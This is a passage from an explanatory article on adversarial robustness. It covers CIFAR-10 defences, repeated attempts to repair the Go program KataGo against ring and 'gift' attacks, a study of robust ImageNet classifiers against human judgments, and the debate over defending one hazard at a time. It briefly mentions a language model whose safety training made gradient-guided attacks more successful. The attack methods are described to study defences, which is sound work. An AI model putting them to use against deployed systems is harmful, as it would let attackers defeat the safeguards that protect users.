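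PixMix, which mixes training pictures with abstract patterns, raised the average of an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from 37.3% to 45.1% and also improved its clean accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues report a much larger gain, from 21.4% to 51.1%, for a method that trains against several pixel limits. However, they elsewhere report 45.8% for a network of the same design trained against ℓ2 changes alone, so the real gain may be nearer five points. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) notes that little theory exists to predict when a defence will work against unforeseen attacks, so developers have to find out by testing.

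### Three attempts to repair KataGo

The Go program KataGo is a good test of whether a repair carries over, because its weakness to the ring attack was well understood and human players easily learn to avoid the trick. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the ring attack.
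- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.
- **A different network.** They trained a new Go program based on a transformer, in case the flaw came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local filters.

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. After studying the practice positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and each version from the nine rounds learned to beat the previous attacker in over 95% of games when it looked far enough ahead. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers. The win rates depend heavily on how many positions the defended program examines before each move.

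| Defence | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
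| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

Only the gift attack exploited a new kind of weakness. In it, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The other attackers all used variants of the ring, changing its size or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, so KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

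The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained ring attacker almost always lost once the defended program examined 4,096 positions, whereas the original attacker had beaten the unrepaired KataGo in 97% of games at that setting. But this ring attacker took less than 5% as much computing to train as the program it attacked, and the gift attacker took 6%. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to favour the defender, because the rules allow few moves and a program can be robust without playing worse in ordinary games.

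### Whether robust classifiers see as people do

Some researchers hope that a network forced to ignore tiny pixel changes will rely on the shapes that people use, and so handle unfamiliar attacks as a person would. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four ImageNet classifiers that had been among the most robust to ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

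The researchers took the classifiers two at a time and used an image generator to search for pictures that the two confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

Each classifier agreed with people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, about the same as guessing. People's choices matched the majority view of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, no classifier matched them significantly more often than chance.

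This result is partly due to the design. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other, and the four scores have to average about 50%. No classifier matched people far better than the rest, although the design allowed for that.

Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often.

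This is strong evidence that robustness to small changes is not enough for human-like perception. Adversarial training may still help, because Reznik and colleagues didn't test ordinarily trained networks for comparison. They cite earlier experiments on simpler pictures in which people tended to agree with a robust network rather than an ordinary one. The generated pictures are also very different from any photograph, and training at 4/255 doesn't directly constrain a network's answers on such pictures. A carmaker therefore cannot infer from a good score at 8/255 that its classifier will read a defaced sign as a driver would.

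### The dispute over defending one hazard at a time

Supporters of working on one hazard at a time argue that nobody can measure progress without a defined attacker and a fixed set of changes. Rando and colleagues made this case for small pixel changes. The tests of unforeseen attacks partly support it, since Kaufmann and colleagues had to define each of their eight attacks as precisely as an ℓ∞ limit before they could score anything. Moderate training against one attack also improved resistance to most of the others, so it did more than push the attacker towards a different attack.

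Critics answer that attackers will switch to whatever the developer left out. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, accepts that a decade of work has made small pixel changes harder to exploit, but says real attackers can also use rotations, patches and many other changes. Kang and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. The critics' best evidence is the network that fell from 71.0% to 8.7% when the attacker could also rotate pictures, and the loss of robustness to other attacks under very strong ℓ∞ training. Similarly, safety training helped the language model SafeRL against fluent attacks but made a gradient-guided search more successful.

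The KataGo results only partly support the critics' account. The gift attack fits it, but most of the new attackers won by exploiting the original weakness again. The developers had not fully fixed that weakness, so a broader list of hazards would not have solved the problem. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks, which would require ways to find attacks with less computing. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

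None of these experiments followed real attackers after a repair, so they show which other attacks would work but not how often people would switch to them. That depends on how much effort switching takes. A vandal who already has stickers loses nothing when a carmaker blocks small pixel changes, while someone who has spent months on a ring attack may give up when it stops working.

The carmaker can use single-hazard tests without relying on any one of them. It can keep a separate score for each mode so that engineers can see what a repair changed, and report the union accuracy as the result that matters for safety. It should also keep at least one plausible mode, such as stickers of a new shape, out of training and tuning. If a repair raises the score at 8/255 but lowers the score on those stickers, the carmaker should not release it just because the first score improved.
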